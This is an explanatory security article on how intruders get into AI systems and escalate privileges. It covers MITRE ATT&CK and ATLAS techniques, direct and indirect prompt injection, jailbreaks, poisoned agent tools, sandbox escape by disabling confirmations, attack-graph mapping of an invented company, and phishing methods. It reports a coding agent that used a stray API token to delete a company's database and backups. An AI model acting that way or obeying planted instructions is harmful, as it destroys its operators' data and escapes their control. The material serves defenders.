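# How attackers gain access to AI systems and escalate privileges: phishing, supply-chain compromise and valid accounts

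## AI systems as targets, and how ATT&CK and ATLAS classify attacks

As a target, an AI system includes the model and everything that builds, stores and runs it or connects it to the rest of an organisation. Most of this is ordinary software, such as servers, code repositories, cloud accounts and web applications. Intruders can get into it using methods older than language models, including deceptive emails, stolen passwords and flaws in public websites. They can also use methods specific to AI, such as hiding code in a model file or placing text in a web page that a language model may act on as though its user had typed it.

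Defenders describe old and new attack methods using two public catalogues from MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation. ATT&CK covers intruders' behaviour in general, arranged by goal and method. ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is its companion for attacks on AI.

### The parts of an AI system and what intruders want from them

A company might run an assistant that answers its support staff's questions from company documents, looks up customer accounts and drafts emails.

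An AI system is built around a model, which is stored as a file. Most of the file consists of weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying its owner. The July release of the ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) lists this theft among the harms an intruder can cause. An intruder may gain more by changing the file than by copying it. Files in some formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them. Other formats, such as GGUF, can package the weights with the template that assembles the text the model receives. An intruder who edits that template can add standing instructions to every conversation without changing the weights.

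Anyone who can add, remove or relabel training examples can influence a model before the model file exists. They can shape what the model learns and plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input. The backdoor may remain in the model after the bad data is removed. Companies often hire outside firms to label their private data, so an attacker may gain access through a supplier.

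The support assistant also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches an index of documents and gives the best matches to the model. The index can hold most of an organisation's internal documents, which sometimes contain passwords. An intruder may want to read the index or add a document that the model will read later.

A registry stores finished models, or container images that package a model with the software it needs, under names and version tags. Other machines fetch them by name, so an intruder who overwrites a tagged image reaches every machine that later pulls it. The build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software, is often one of those machines. It is also a valuable target itself because it routinely runs code and usually holds the credentials for publishing the software it builds.

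Many organisations send their requests to outside model providers through an AI gateway, which handles billing, logging and spending limits in one place. The gateway also holds the keys for all of those providers, which makes it a target because stolen keys can be sold. In LLMjacking, thieves run language models at the victim's expense, and MITRE records that some of them resell the access through proxy services.

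The assistant becomes an agent once it can act through tools, which are functions or services it can call, for instance to query the customer database or send an email. Suppliers often deliver tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which follow a common standard for connecting models to other software. Thousands of these servers are public. An intruder wants the agent for its permissions, which commonly exceed those of a standard user account. A poisoned tool is another route to those permissions, because it can change how the agent uses its other tools.

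All these parts use credentials to connect to each other. The agent needs a key for the customer database, the pipeline needs a token for the registry, and the gateway needs a key for each provider. Secure stores for these credentials exist, but MITRE notes that people often leave credentials in an agent's configuration files for convenience. Session cookies are a further risk because a cookie represents a login that has already succeeded, so an attacker who copies one may get past multi-factor authentication without the victim's password or code. How far an intruder gets from any one part depends heavily on which credentials that part holds and what each permits.

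### Tactics, techniques and identifiers

Both catalogues classify each step of an attack by its goal, which MITRE calls a tactic, and its method, which MITRE calls a technique. Initial access is the tactic of gaining a first foothold in a system, and phishing is one technique for it. Privilege escalation is the tactic of gaining higher permissions than the foothold gave. An intruder who logs in to the support assistant with a clerk's stolen password has gained initial access. If the intruder then gets the assistant to open records the clerk isn't allowed to see, that is privilege escalation.

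Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower variants. The July 2026 ATLAS file, numbered 2026.07, contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from using a public interface to having full knowledge of a model's internals, and AI attack staging, which covers preparation such as training a substitute model to practise on.

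ATT&CK is larger than ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 came out on 13 October 2026, and a patch, version 20.1, has followed. Its Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques; separate parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. The tactics of the two catalogues no longer match exactly. In April, ATT&CK's maintainers split defense evasion into two new tactics, stealth and defense impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 19. The July ATLAS file keeps defense evasion as a single tactic.

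The catalogues also differ in which techniques they include. MITRE (2026) described ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS includes techniques that only researchers have shown to work, so each of its entries needs a label for the strength of the evidence.

ATLAS and ATT&CK identifiers are easy to confuse. An ATLAS identifier begins with AML, followed by TA and a number for a tactic, or T and a number for a technique. A sub-technique adds a point and three digits to the technique's identifier. AML.T0012 is the valid accounts technique, while AML.TA0012 is the privilege escalation tactic. The numbering also differs between the two catalogues. AML.TA0004 is initial access in ATLAS, but TA0004 is privilege escalation in ATT&CK, so an incident report that omits the AML prefix may refer to the wrong entry.

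MITRE records how ATLAS entries relate in the data file behind the ATLAS website. The file links each technique to the one or more tactics it achieves, and each mitigation to the techniques it counters, with a sentence or two explaining how. One such explanation, for malicious agent tools, recommends introducing a controlled untrusted tool to test whether the checks on its source, integrity and permissions work.

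These links make it possible to compare attacks that look different. In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Its researchers used the map to identify chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. Controls at chokepoints are a good use of a limited security budget because each one interferes with several attacks at once. The centre has also begun to turn ATLAS entries into exercises. In May, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported that its first scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

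### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection means writing input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instructions as a user of the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in content that the model reads while doing its task, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. This requires no account on the system. For the support assistant, a customer's complaint could carry the instructions. ATLAS also lists a third variant, triggered injection, in which planted instructions stay inactive in the victim's environment until a user's action or a system event activates them.

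Attackers can hide instructions from the person whose agent reads them. They can match the colour of the text to the background, or put the instructions in an image's pixels or a file's metadata. ATT&CK text hosted by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense also describes invisible Unicode characters inside emails and documents that look harmless.

A jailbreak is a related technique that gets a model to ignore its safety training or other guardrails and produce what its developer meant it to withhold. A prompt injection doesn't have to make the model do anything prohibited. For example, an email agent is allowed to forward emails, but forwarding one can do harm if the agent is following an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

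For a defender, the path by which planted text arrives matters more than its wording, because each path needs its own control. MITRE sorts the cases by who controls the channel:

- If the attacker owns the website that the agent visits, the technique is drive-by compromise (AML.T0078).
- If the text enters through one of the victim's own public applications, such as a ticketing system, it is prompt infiltration (AML.T0093).
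- If the attacker has altered a data source that an honest tool then reads faithfully, it is agent tool data poisoning (AML.T0099).
- If the tool itself is malicious and returns the instructions as its answer, it is agent tool poisoning (AML.T0110).

A single attack can fall under more than one of these. For example, text that enters a knowledge base through a public form may count as both prompt infiltration and data poisoning.

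### Techniques for getting in and gaining permissions

The table lists every technique that the July 2026 ATLAS file links to initial access or privilege escalation, with the ATT&CK counterpart where MITRE supplies one. Valid accounts appears twice because the file links it to both tactics.

| Tactic | ATLAS technique | What the intruder does | ATT&CK counterpart | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
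| Initial access | AI supply chain compromise (AML.T0010) | Tampers with hardware, software, data, models, containers or agent tools that the victim relies on | None given | Realized |
| Initial access | Valid accounts (AML.T0012) | Uses real credentials that belong to someone else | T1078 | Realized |
| Initial access | Evade AI model (AML.T0015) | Fools a model that guards the entrance, for example with a deepfake at a face check | None given | Realized |
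| Initial access | Exploit public-facing application (AML.T0049) | Uses a flaw in software that faces the internet | T1190 | Realized |
| Initial access | Phishing (AML.T0052) | Sends deceptive messages to people | T1566 | Realized |
| Initial access | Drive-by compromise (AML.T0078) | Waits for a user or an agent to visit a hostile website | T1189 | Demonstrated |
| Initial access | Prompt infiltration via public-facing application (AML.T0093) | Plants instructions in email, shared documents or tickets for an AI to read later | None given | Demonstrated |
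| Privilege escalation | Valid accounts (AML.T0012) | Uses credentials that carry higher permissions | T1078 | Realized |
| Privilege escalation | AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) | Gets an agent to use tools that the intruder cannot use directly | None given | Demonstrated |
| Privilege escalation | LLM jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Overrides a model's guardrails in order to invoke tools or perform actions | None given | Realized |
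| Privilege escalation | Escape to host (AML.T0105) | Breaks out of a container or sandbox to the machine beneath | T1611 | Demonstrated |

Five of the ten techniques have an ATT&CK counterpart: valid accounts, exploitation of a public-facing application, phishing, drive-by compromise and escape to host. MITRE tags these five with the platform "Enterprise" and the other five with some form of AI. An organisation that already defends its accounts, websites, staff and containers well has covered a good part of the list, provided that the same controls apply to its AI systems, including any set up outside the usual security process.

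ATT&CK can cover a subject even where its column is blank. Its supply-chain technique, T1195, covers ordinary software. MITRE restricts AML.T0010 to the parts of the supply chain that are specific to AI and gives no link between the two techniques. A compromised Python package used by AI developers could reasonably go under either, so a defender should consult both.

Valid accounts has the opposite problem, because its ATLAS and ATT&CK entries are linked but differ in scope. ATLAS connects the technique to initial access and privilege escalation. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* for ATT&CK, in text that predates the April split, also names persistence and defense evasion. These matter in practice because an intruder with a working credential can return at will, and may avoid malware altogether so that the activity looks like the account owner's. The cloud accounts sub-technique in MITRE's *Valid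 Accounts* pages extends all this to service accounts, which are accounts used by programs, and AI systems depend on many of them.

Of the privilege escalation techniques listed, only agent tool invocation has no close precedent in older intrusions. Administrators may give an agent tools that its users cannot reach, so anyone who can steer the agent can use them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Escape to host is a much older technique, but it takes a new form with agents. An intruder who can edit an agent's configuration may turn off user confirmations and have tools run on the host machine, outside the sandbox meant to contain them.

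### Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized

MITRE added the maturity label in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. Realized means attackers have used it in a real incident.

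Six of the ten techniques in the table are labelled Realized. The other four are labelled Demonstrated: drive-by compromise, prompt infiltration, agent tool invocation and escape to host. None of the ten is supported by laboratory evidence alone. The label for drive-by compromise refers only to attacks on AI systems, since criminals have long used hostile websites to attack ordinary browsers.

A technique's label may not apply to all its sub-techniques, which can differ widely. AI supply chain compromise is labeled Realized, as are its sub-techniques for software, data, models and agent tools, but container registry compromise is only Demonstrated and hardware compromise only Feasible. Prompt injection is also Realized, while its indirect form is Demonstrated.

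The labels also sometimes understate the evidence in their own entries. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing as Feasible, the lowest grade, but the same entry describes extensive campaigns against real victims, and its references include a report that the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a scam with a deepfaked finance chief. It is safer to read a label as the minimum that somebody has shown, because a defender who ignored everything below Realized would have ignored that scam.

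### Where the filing can mislead

MITRE lists prompt injection (AML.T0051) and all its variants only under execution, the tactic of getting malicious code to run, although the entry's own description calls it a possible initial access vector. The classification is logical because initial access has separate entries for delivering the text, drive-by compromise and prompt infiltration, and the injection takes effect only when the model processes that text. But a security team that works through the catalogue one tactic at a time could check every initial access technique without considering how its model handles hostile text.

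ATT&CK added AI prompt injection in version 20, according to Chris Rees in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site for security exams. Rees counts nine additions in that version. The July ATLAS file is older than that release and has no link to the new entry.

An attack through a single poisoned agent tool can involve even more of the catalogue's entries. Suppose an attacker writes an email tool that sends each message as requested but secretly sends the attacker a copy. Publishing the tool is resource development (AML.T0115.002). When the support team installs it, the attacker gains initial access (AML.T0010.005). The agent's first use of the tool is execution (AML.T0011.002), and the tool's continuing influence over the agent is persistence (AML.T0110). Copying the messages to the attacker is exfiltration, the tactic of getting data out (AML.T0086). If the tool was harmless at first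 and became malicious in an update, MITRE also lists that change under defense evasion (AML.T0109).

All of these entries describe one attacker using one tool, so statistics that count incidents by tactic may count the same event several times, and two analysts can correctly classify the same incident differently. The separate entries help defenders because each marks a different point at which a control could act: reviewing the tool before installation, limiting what it may do when the agent calls it, and monitoring what leaves the network.

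Summaries of ATLAS also go out of date as MITRE adds to it. In September 2025 it had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, and MITRE was working with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, to add the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for the November 2025 version. By July 2026 there were 101 techniques. MITRE added the sixteenth tactic, lateral movement, on 27 October 2025. It covers how an intruder moves from one system to another, including model registries, notebooks and training pipelines. Descriptions of ATLAS that omit this tactic are out of date.

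Even the current ATLAS file contains errors. Its entry on using a stolen session cookie cites AML.T0103 as the technique for stealing the cookie, but AML.T0103 is deploying an AI agent, and the correct identifier is AML.T0113. The file also maps two different techniques, exploitation for credential access and exploitation for defense evasion, to the same ATT&CK technique, T1211. Anyone who copies identifiers into a detection rule or an audit should check them against the technique names.

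## Mapping who and what can reach an AI system

ATT&CK and ATLAS list methods that intruders use in general. The methods that would work against a particular organisation depend on its accounts, keys and connections, so a defender needs a map of those, usually an attack graph. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces the term to Phillips and Swiler in 1998. Each node in their graphs was a possible state of the system during an attack, and each edge was a change of state caused by the attacker's action.

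Administrators are most familiar with a simpler attack graph, which maps Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company network. Its nodes are accounts, computers and groups, and its edges are the permissions that connect them. Both attackers and administrators use a tool called BloodHound to draw this graph, according to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022).

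A map of an AI system also has to include agents, their tools and the text they read. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to read out a new text message. The message contains an instruction, the agent forwards it to a second agent that manages the device's settings, and the second agent tries to uninstall an app. This route wouldn't appear in a list of accounts because the sender of the message doesn't have an account.

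### The inventory, step by step

The inventory starts with every person, service account and agent that can reach the system, and each entry needs a named owner. A Cloud Security Alliance classification, described in THE Journal's *Report Recommends Separate Governance Model for 'Non-Human Identities'* (2026), divides the non-human entries into service and integration accounts, workloads, infrastructure, devices and autonomous agents.

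Agents are hard to list because many have no account of their own. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals; 43% reported agents using shared service accounts, and 31% reported agents working under a human user's identity. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the figures are better evidence that these practices are common than of how common they are. If three agents share one account, the inventory should list all three, since disabling the account will stop them all.

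The next list covers the credentials that each person, account and agent holds. For each credential, the team records what it permits, where copies exist, when it expires, who can revoke it and what would stop working if it were revoked. The inventory should give each credential's name and location but never its value, because an attacker who stole an inventory containing the values could use them to gain access.

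An AI system also takes in text and components from outside. The text includes email, web pages, support tickets and whatever an agent's tools return. The components are things somebody installs, such as packages, models, datasets and agent tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends a trusted registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the American standards institute, recommends listing models, APIs, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. NIST wrote that advice for AI used in cyber defence, but the list suits any AI system.

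Finally, the team connects the lists by recording what each entry can log in to, write to, read secrets from and feed text to. The team should get this information from exported permissions, agent settings and pipeline definitions, because people mostly remember the access they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several clouds in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites tests of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, where six agents chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30% of cases. The map should therefore include unused permissions, even those an agent has no reason to use.

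Some MCP tool servers keep a legitimate user's authorisation and apply it to later callers, according to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026). An attacker's agent can then act through the server without stealing a credential. For each tool server, the map should show everyone who can call it as well as the person who authorised it.

### From lists to a directed graph

Each connection becomes an arrow, or directed edge. An agent that can read a database has an arrow to the database. If the agent's model processes what it reads, there is also an arrow from the database to the agent, because anyone who can write to the database can feed text to the agent.

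One node represents outsiders, who start with only the permissions the public has. Initial access is an edge from that node into the organisation, and privilege escalation is a path along which the intruder's set of permissions grows. To find how far an intruder could get, the team starts with the permissions the intruder has on arrival, adds those that every usable edge provides, and repeats until a full pass adds nothing new. The final set is the reach of that entry point.

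Agents can quickly expand this set. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all the agent's tools.

### Three paths through an invented company

Tarn is an invented company that sells booking software to hotels. Its support agent reads every email customers send, can query the whole customer database and can send replies. Tarn's AI gateway holds the keys for the company's accounts with two model providers. Anyone with the gateway's administrator key can send requests and view those keys. An engineer keeps a copy of the administrator key on a laptop.

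Tarn's build pipeline downloads public packages, runs tests and publishes the finished software with a release token. It does all this in a single job, so any code that runs in the job can read the token. The job also holds a copy of the gateway's administrator key because some tests call a model.

Three paths lead from outside to something valuable:

- Email to database: outsider → support mailbox → support agent → customer database
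- Laptop key to model account: outsider → engineer's laptop → gateway → providers' keys → model accounts
- Package to release token: outsider → public package → build job → release token

On the first path, an outsider who can only send email can read every hotel's record if the support agent follows instructions in the email. On the second, a thief who copies the laptop's key can collect the providers' keys and run models directly at Tarn's expense. On the third, code inside a bad package takes the release token, which lets the attacker publish software under Tarn's name.

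Drawing the three paths together shows a fourth, in which the bad package also takes the gateway key from the build job and uses it to reach the model accounts. Tarn could therefore lose those accounts even if every laptop were perfectly protected.

Paths can cross this way in real systems too. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* describes a research case called Clinejection, which began with text in the title of a bug report, much like Tarn's email path. An AI agent that sorted the reports followed the text, and the attack ended with the theft of credentials for publishing the software, as in Tarn's package path.

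### Removing one permission at a time

The table shows what happens when Tarn removes a single permission and leaves everything else as it was.

| Permission removed | Email to database | Laptop key to model account | Package to release token | Package to model account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent may read every customer's record | Closed, except for one record | Open | Open | Open |
| Support agent may send replies without a clerk's approval | Open | Open | Open | Open |
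| Laptop may hold the gateway key | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| Gateway key may display the providers' keys | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Build job may read the release token | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| Build job may hold the gateway key | Open | Open | Open | Closed |

The first change limits the agent to the record of the customer it is answering. Software outside the model has to select that record using a verified login or address, because an attacker can put any hotel's name in an email. Requiring a clerk to approve replies gives Tarn a chance to stop the records from leaving by email, but it doesn't close any path to them, since the agent can still read the whole database.

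Stopping the gateway from displaying the providers' keys is the most useful single change because it closes two paths. A thief with the administrator key could still send requests through the gateway until Tarn revoked the key. Deleting the laptop's copy would help only if Tarn did it before the theft.

Tarn can keep the release token away from the bad package by moving publishing into a separate job that never runs third-party code, although the package may still tamper with the software that the job publishes. Excess permissions are very common in build pipelines. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs attached to code repositories, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

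Narrowing the database access, hiding the providers' keys and separating the release token from the build would together close all four paths, except to the one record that the agent still needs. No single change would close all four. Research on Active Directory treats choosing what to remove as an optimisation problem. In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021), the defender can block only a limited number of edges, and some edges can't be blocked at all. Email from strangers to Tarn's mailbox is one such edge, because a support address has to accept it.

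### Which path to fix first

A company can rank access paths by reach and ease of revocation. Reach is the set of permissions a path leads to, weighted by the harm someone could do with them. Ease of revocation depends on how quickly the company could cut off the path during an attack, how many credentials it would have to replace, and what damage would remain.

For Tarn, the path from package to release token comes first, because an attacker who gets the token could send a harmful update to every hotel that uses the product. Tarn can revoke the token in minutes, but it can't withdraw software that the hotels have already installed.

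The path from email to database comes second. It exposes every customer's record. Disabling the agent's service account would immediately stop further queries, but it wouldn't recover records already taken.

The two paths to the model accounts come last because most of the harm would be usage charges. Closing them quickly would still be awkward, because Tarn would have to replace the gateway key and both providers' keys, and its build tests would fail until someone installed the new gateway key.

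Estimates of how long revocation takes tend to be too low unless someone has tried revoking access. Only 29% of Baron's respondents were very confident they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 7% reported no clear way to do so.

A team can also consider how likely each step is to succeed. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* gives every edge its own failure rate, so an unreliable path counts for less. Reliable rates are hard to get for agents, because an attacker whose injected instructions fail can reword them and try again. The evidence probably supports only a rough division into easy and hard. Tarn might therefore reasonably move the email path to the top, since an attacker needs only an email address to try it.

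A company of Tarn's size could draw this map on a whiteboard. Larger systems need software, and *ATAG* (2025) provides an algorithm that lists the attack paths through an application built on AI agents, with the risk of each. The map can be useful before it is complete. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), a paper on AI agents that test networks for weaknesses, scores chains of attack steps while the graph is still growing.

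### What maps usually leave out

Staff often set up agents without approval. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) defines these "shadow AI identities" as agents that operate without governance controls, a documented owner or a security review. Periodic access reviews are unlikely to find them, because those reviews rely on managers and employees to confirm people's permissions.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations had no policies for creating AI identities and more than 16% didn't track the creation of new ones. Oasis Security, which sells products for managing such identities, sponsored the research.

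An organisation can find unlisted agents by checking providers' invoices, gateway logs and the list of apps that staff have connected to their email. NIST suggests sorting network traffic into four groups: people, ordinary automated jobs, internal AI and outsiders. Internal AI traffic that matches no entry in the inventory probably comes from an unregistered agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically comparing the registry with the live agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. An unapproved agent then stops working, which gives whoever set it up a reason to come forward.

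Forgotten keys are another common gap. Replacing credentials on a schedule, known as rotation, limits how long a lost copy remains useful, but it is rare for machine credentials. The *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) found that only 8% of organisations rotated more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, while 59% rotated fewer than half. Sponsors had no role in the survey's design or analysis. A key in an old script should stay on the map, with all its permissions, until somebody revokes it.

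A single key can connect a test system to systems that hold real customer data, but teams may leave test systems off the map because they hold none themselves. Intrinsec reports a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent was working in a company's staging environment, a copy of the live system used to test changes. The agent found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's database and backups in about nine seconds. No attacker was involved. The token had blanket permissions, including permission to delete storage.

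Suppliers' access is easy to overlook because their staff and systems don't appear in the company's directory. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example close to Tarn's. A company adds an outside scheduling component to its support agent and grants the component broad access at the start. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent's stored approvals, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The map needs a separate edge from outside to the component, because the attacker can get in without going through the company's mailbox or accounts.

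A supplier's access can also widen after the first review. *MCP-38* describes tool servers that request more permissions as they add features, and keep them after the features are gone. A supplier's update is therefore a reason to recheck the connections on the map, even when the company has changed nothing.

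## Phishing of staff and deceptive messages to agents

Two of the paths on Tarn's map can begin with a message. An email to the support mailbox reaches the agent that reads that mailbox, and an email to the engineer may get an intruder onto the laptop that holds the gateway key. Phishing (AML.T0052) means sending people deceptive messages to obtain credentials or access. MITRE lists two sub-techniques, in which the attacker either has a language model conduct the conversation with the victim (AML.T0052.000) or uses a deepfaked voice or face to imitate someone the victim trusts (AML.T0052.001). Deceptive messages to agents come under other techniques and need other controls.

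### Whose accounts matter most

In an AI system, the accounts that reach furthest usually belong to these people:

- Package maintainers can publish software that other people's machines install automatically.
- Machine-learning engineers work with weights, training data and model registries, and often keep cloud keys on their laptops.
- Administrators of model consoles, the web dashboards for managing an account with a model provider, can create API keys and raise spending limits.
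- Support staff can open customer records, and IT support staff can often reset other people's logins.

MITRE notes that a session cookie stolen from a developer, administrator or support worker may let an intruder read sensitive conversations, change an agent's configuration or reach private data through its tools.

Attackers can often find these people through public code repositories, which show employees' names and the AI frameworks they use. Breaches at suppliers expose more information. After an incident at the analytics supplier Mixpanel, OpenAI warned users of its API that their names and email addresses could help someone write convincing phishing messages. It added that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. Staff can apply that rule without judging how genuine a message looks.

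### What phishing obtains, and which logins resist it

The simplest phishing message links to a fake login page that records the victim's password. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, commonly a one-time code from a text message or an app, so a thief who has only the password can't log in.

Attackers get around login codes with a reverse proxy, a server that sits between the victim and the real site. The victim types the password and code into the attacker's page. The proxy passes both to the real site within seconds and keeps a copy of the session cookie the site returns.

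Device-code phishing uses a service's real login page instead of a fake one. Some services let people log in on a television or a command-line tool by typing a short code into a web page on another device. The attacker starts such a login and sends the victim the code with a plausible reason to enter it. The victim logs in, passes every check and unknowingly approves the attacker's device. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes campaigns in November 2026 that combined device codes with reverse proxies to take over Microsoft and Google accounts.

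A malicious app works similarly. The victim, who is already logged in, sees a genuine request to let the app read email or files and approves it. The app then has its own access token, which may keep working after the victim changes the password.

Passkeys and hardware keys resist fake pages because the person has no secret to type. When someone registers a passkey, their device creates a pair of linked keys, gives the website the public one and keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge and the device signs it with the private key. The browser checks the site's address, and the device will use a passkey only on the site that registered it. A fake page has a different address, so it can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept. A hardware key is a small separate device that does the same. Many passkeys sync through a cloud account, which therefore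 needs equally strong protection.

The table shows where that protection stops.

| What the attacker gets | Does a one-time code stop it? | Does a passkey or hardware key stop it? | Control to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password from a fake page | Usually | Yes | Remove passwords where possible |
| Password, code and cookie through a reverse proxy | No | Yes | Remove weaker ways to log in |
| Approval of the attacker's device | No | No | Block device-code login where nobody needs it |
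| Approval of a malicious app | No | No | Let only administrators approve apps |
| Cookie or token copied by malware | No | No | Control software installation and shorten sessions |

A passkey also gives little protection to an account that still accepts a password and a texted code, since the attacker can ask for those instead. Attackers can also get around a passkey through account recovery. MITRE notes that a few seconds of public audio are enough to clone a voice, so a familiar voice is weak proof of identity when a help desk resets a login. Calling the employee back on a number already on file is a better check.

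Attackers now use passkeys as a theme for phishing. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) covers Microsoft's account of passkey-themed messages that led to compromised cloud accounts. An organisation moving to passkeys should therefore tell staff exactly where to enrol. The phishing theme is not evidence that anyone broke the passkey mechanism.

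Login codes sent by email are more vulnerable when an AI assistant can read the mailbox. In June 2026, Okemwa reported in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* that a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant exposed login codes and other sensitive data.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In early 2026, attackers posed as the founder of a well-known firm to approach Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. Axios is a widely used JavaScript package for sending web requests, and developers install it from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the firm's branding, according to The Hacker News (2026), which attributes the campaign to a North Korean group known as UNC1069.

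According to Assured (2026), the attackers first invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the firm's logos, LinkedIn posts and fake profiles of team members, then scheduled a video meeting on Microsoft Teams. During the meeting, a pop-up displayed a technical error and a message that something on his computer needed updating. The "update" was a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine, and the attackers used it to get his npm credentials. On 31 March they used his account to publish two malicious versions of Axios (Datadog Security Labs, 2026).

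A passkey on the npm account would probably not have stopped the attackers. VentureBeat (2026) reports that they published with a stolen long-lived token, which works without a fresh login. The controls that fit this case are bans on installing anything at a caller's request and on keeping publishing tokens on everyday laptops.

Attackers had phished other npm maintainers a few months earlier, in September 2025. An attack on a developer known as "qix" compromised 18 packages, according to AlgeriaTech. The Shai-Hulud worm started from a single phished account and went on to infect more than 500 packages, according to VentureBeat. GitHub, which owns npm, then overhauled the registry's login system.

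AI companies' names have also become useful bait:

- In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a China-aligned group that posed as an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' logins, as Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported. The aim was insight into American strategy and regulation, according to Jones (2026), in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*.
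- In September 2026 fake OpenAI billing notices sought ChatGPT logins and payment details, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Fake OpenAI Billing Emails Target ChatGPT Users in Credential Harvesting Phishing Scam*.
- Fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and setup guides stole corporate credentials and browser sessions. Sultan (2026), in *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms*, reports that the security company ANY.RUN analysed 1,258 submissions to its sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious files. That figure counts submissions, so it says little about the number of victims.

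The confirmed takeovers in this section are of maintainers' accounts. The campaigns that used AI companies' names targeted those companies' customers, other firms and policy experts. Attackers have also targeted the companies' own staff, and Fortune (2024) covered OpenAI's disclosure of an attempt on its employees. MITRE cites an older case from 2023, in which an attacker used a deepfaked voice to compromise cloud services at Retool, which makes tools for building business software.

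### How well AI-written phishing works

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on personalised AI phishing. The researchers sent one test email to each of 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular awareness training. Their software searched the web for each address and found public information about roughly half of the staff. For most of these people, language models turned the first five search results into a profile, picked a plausible sender and wrote an email.

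For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, taking five minutes to research and two minutes to write each one. The remaining staff got a generic email, either a password-reset notice written by people or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
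| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. As a share of those delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but the effect is probably smaller among comparable staff. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who clicked less often. Among 600 staff who did have public information about them but got a generic email, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups, which suggests personalisation came closer to doubling clicks than tripling them.

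Even a doubling matters when each AI-written email costs less than three cents and takes about 45 seconds on one graphics processor. The researcher's emails worked better but took seven minutes each. Their 24.2% success rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 99 deliveries and a single writer.

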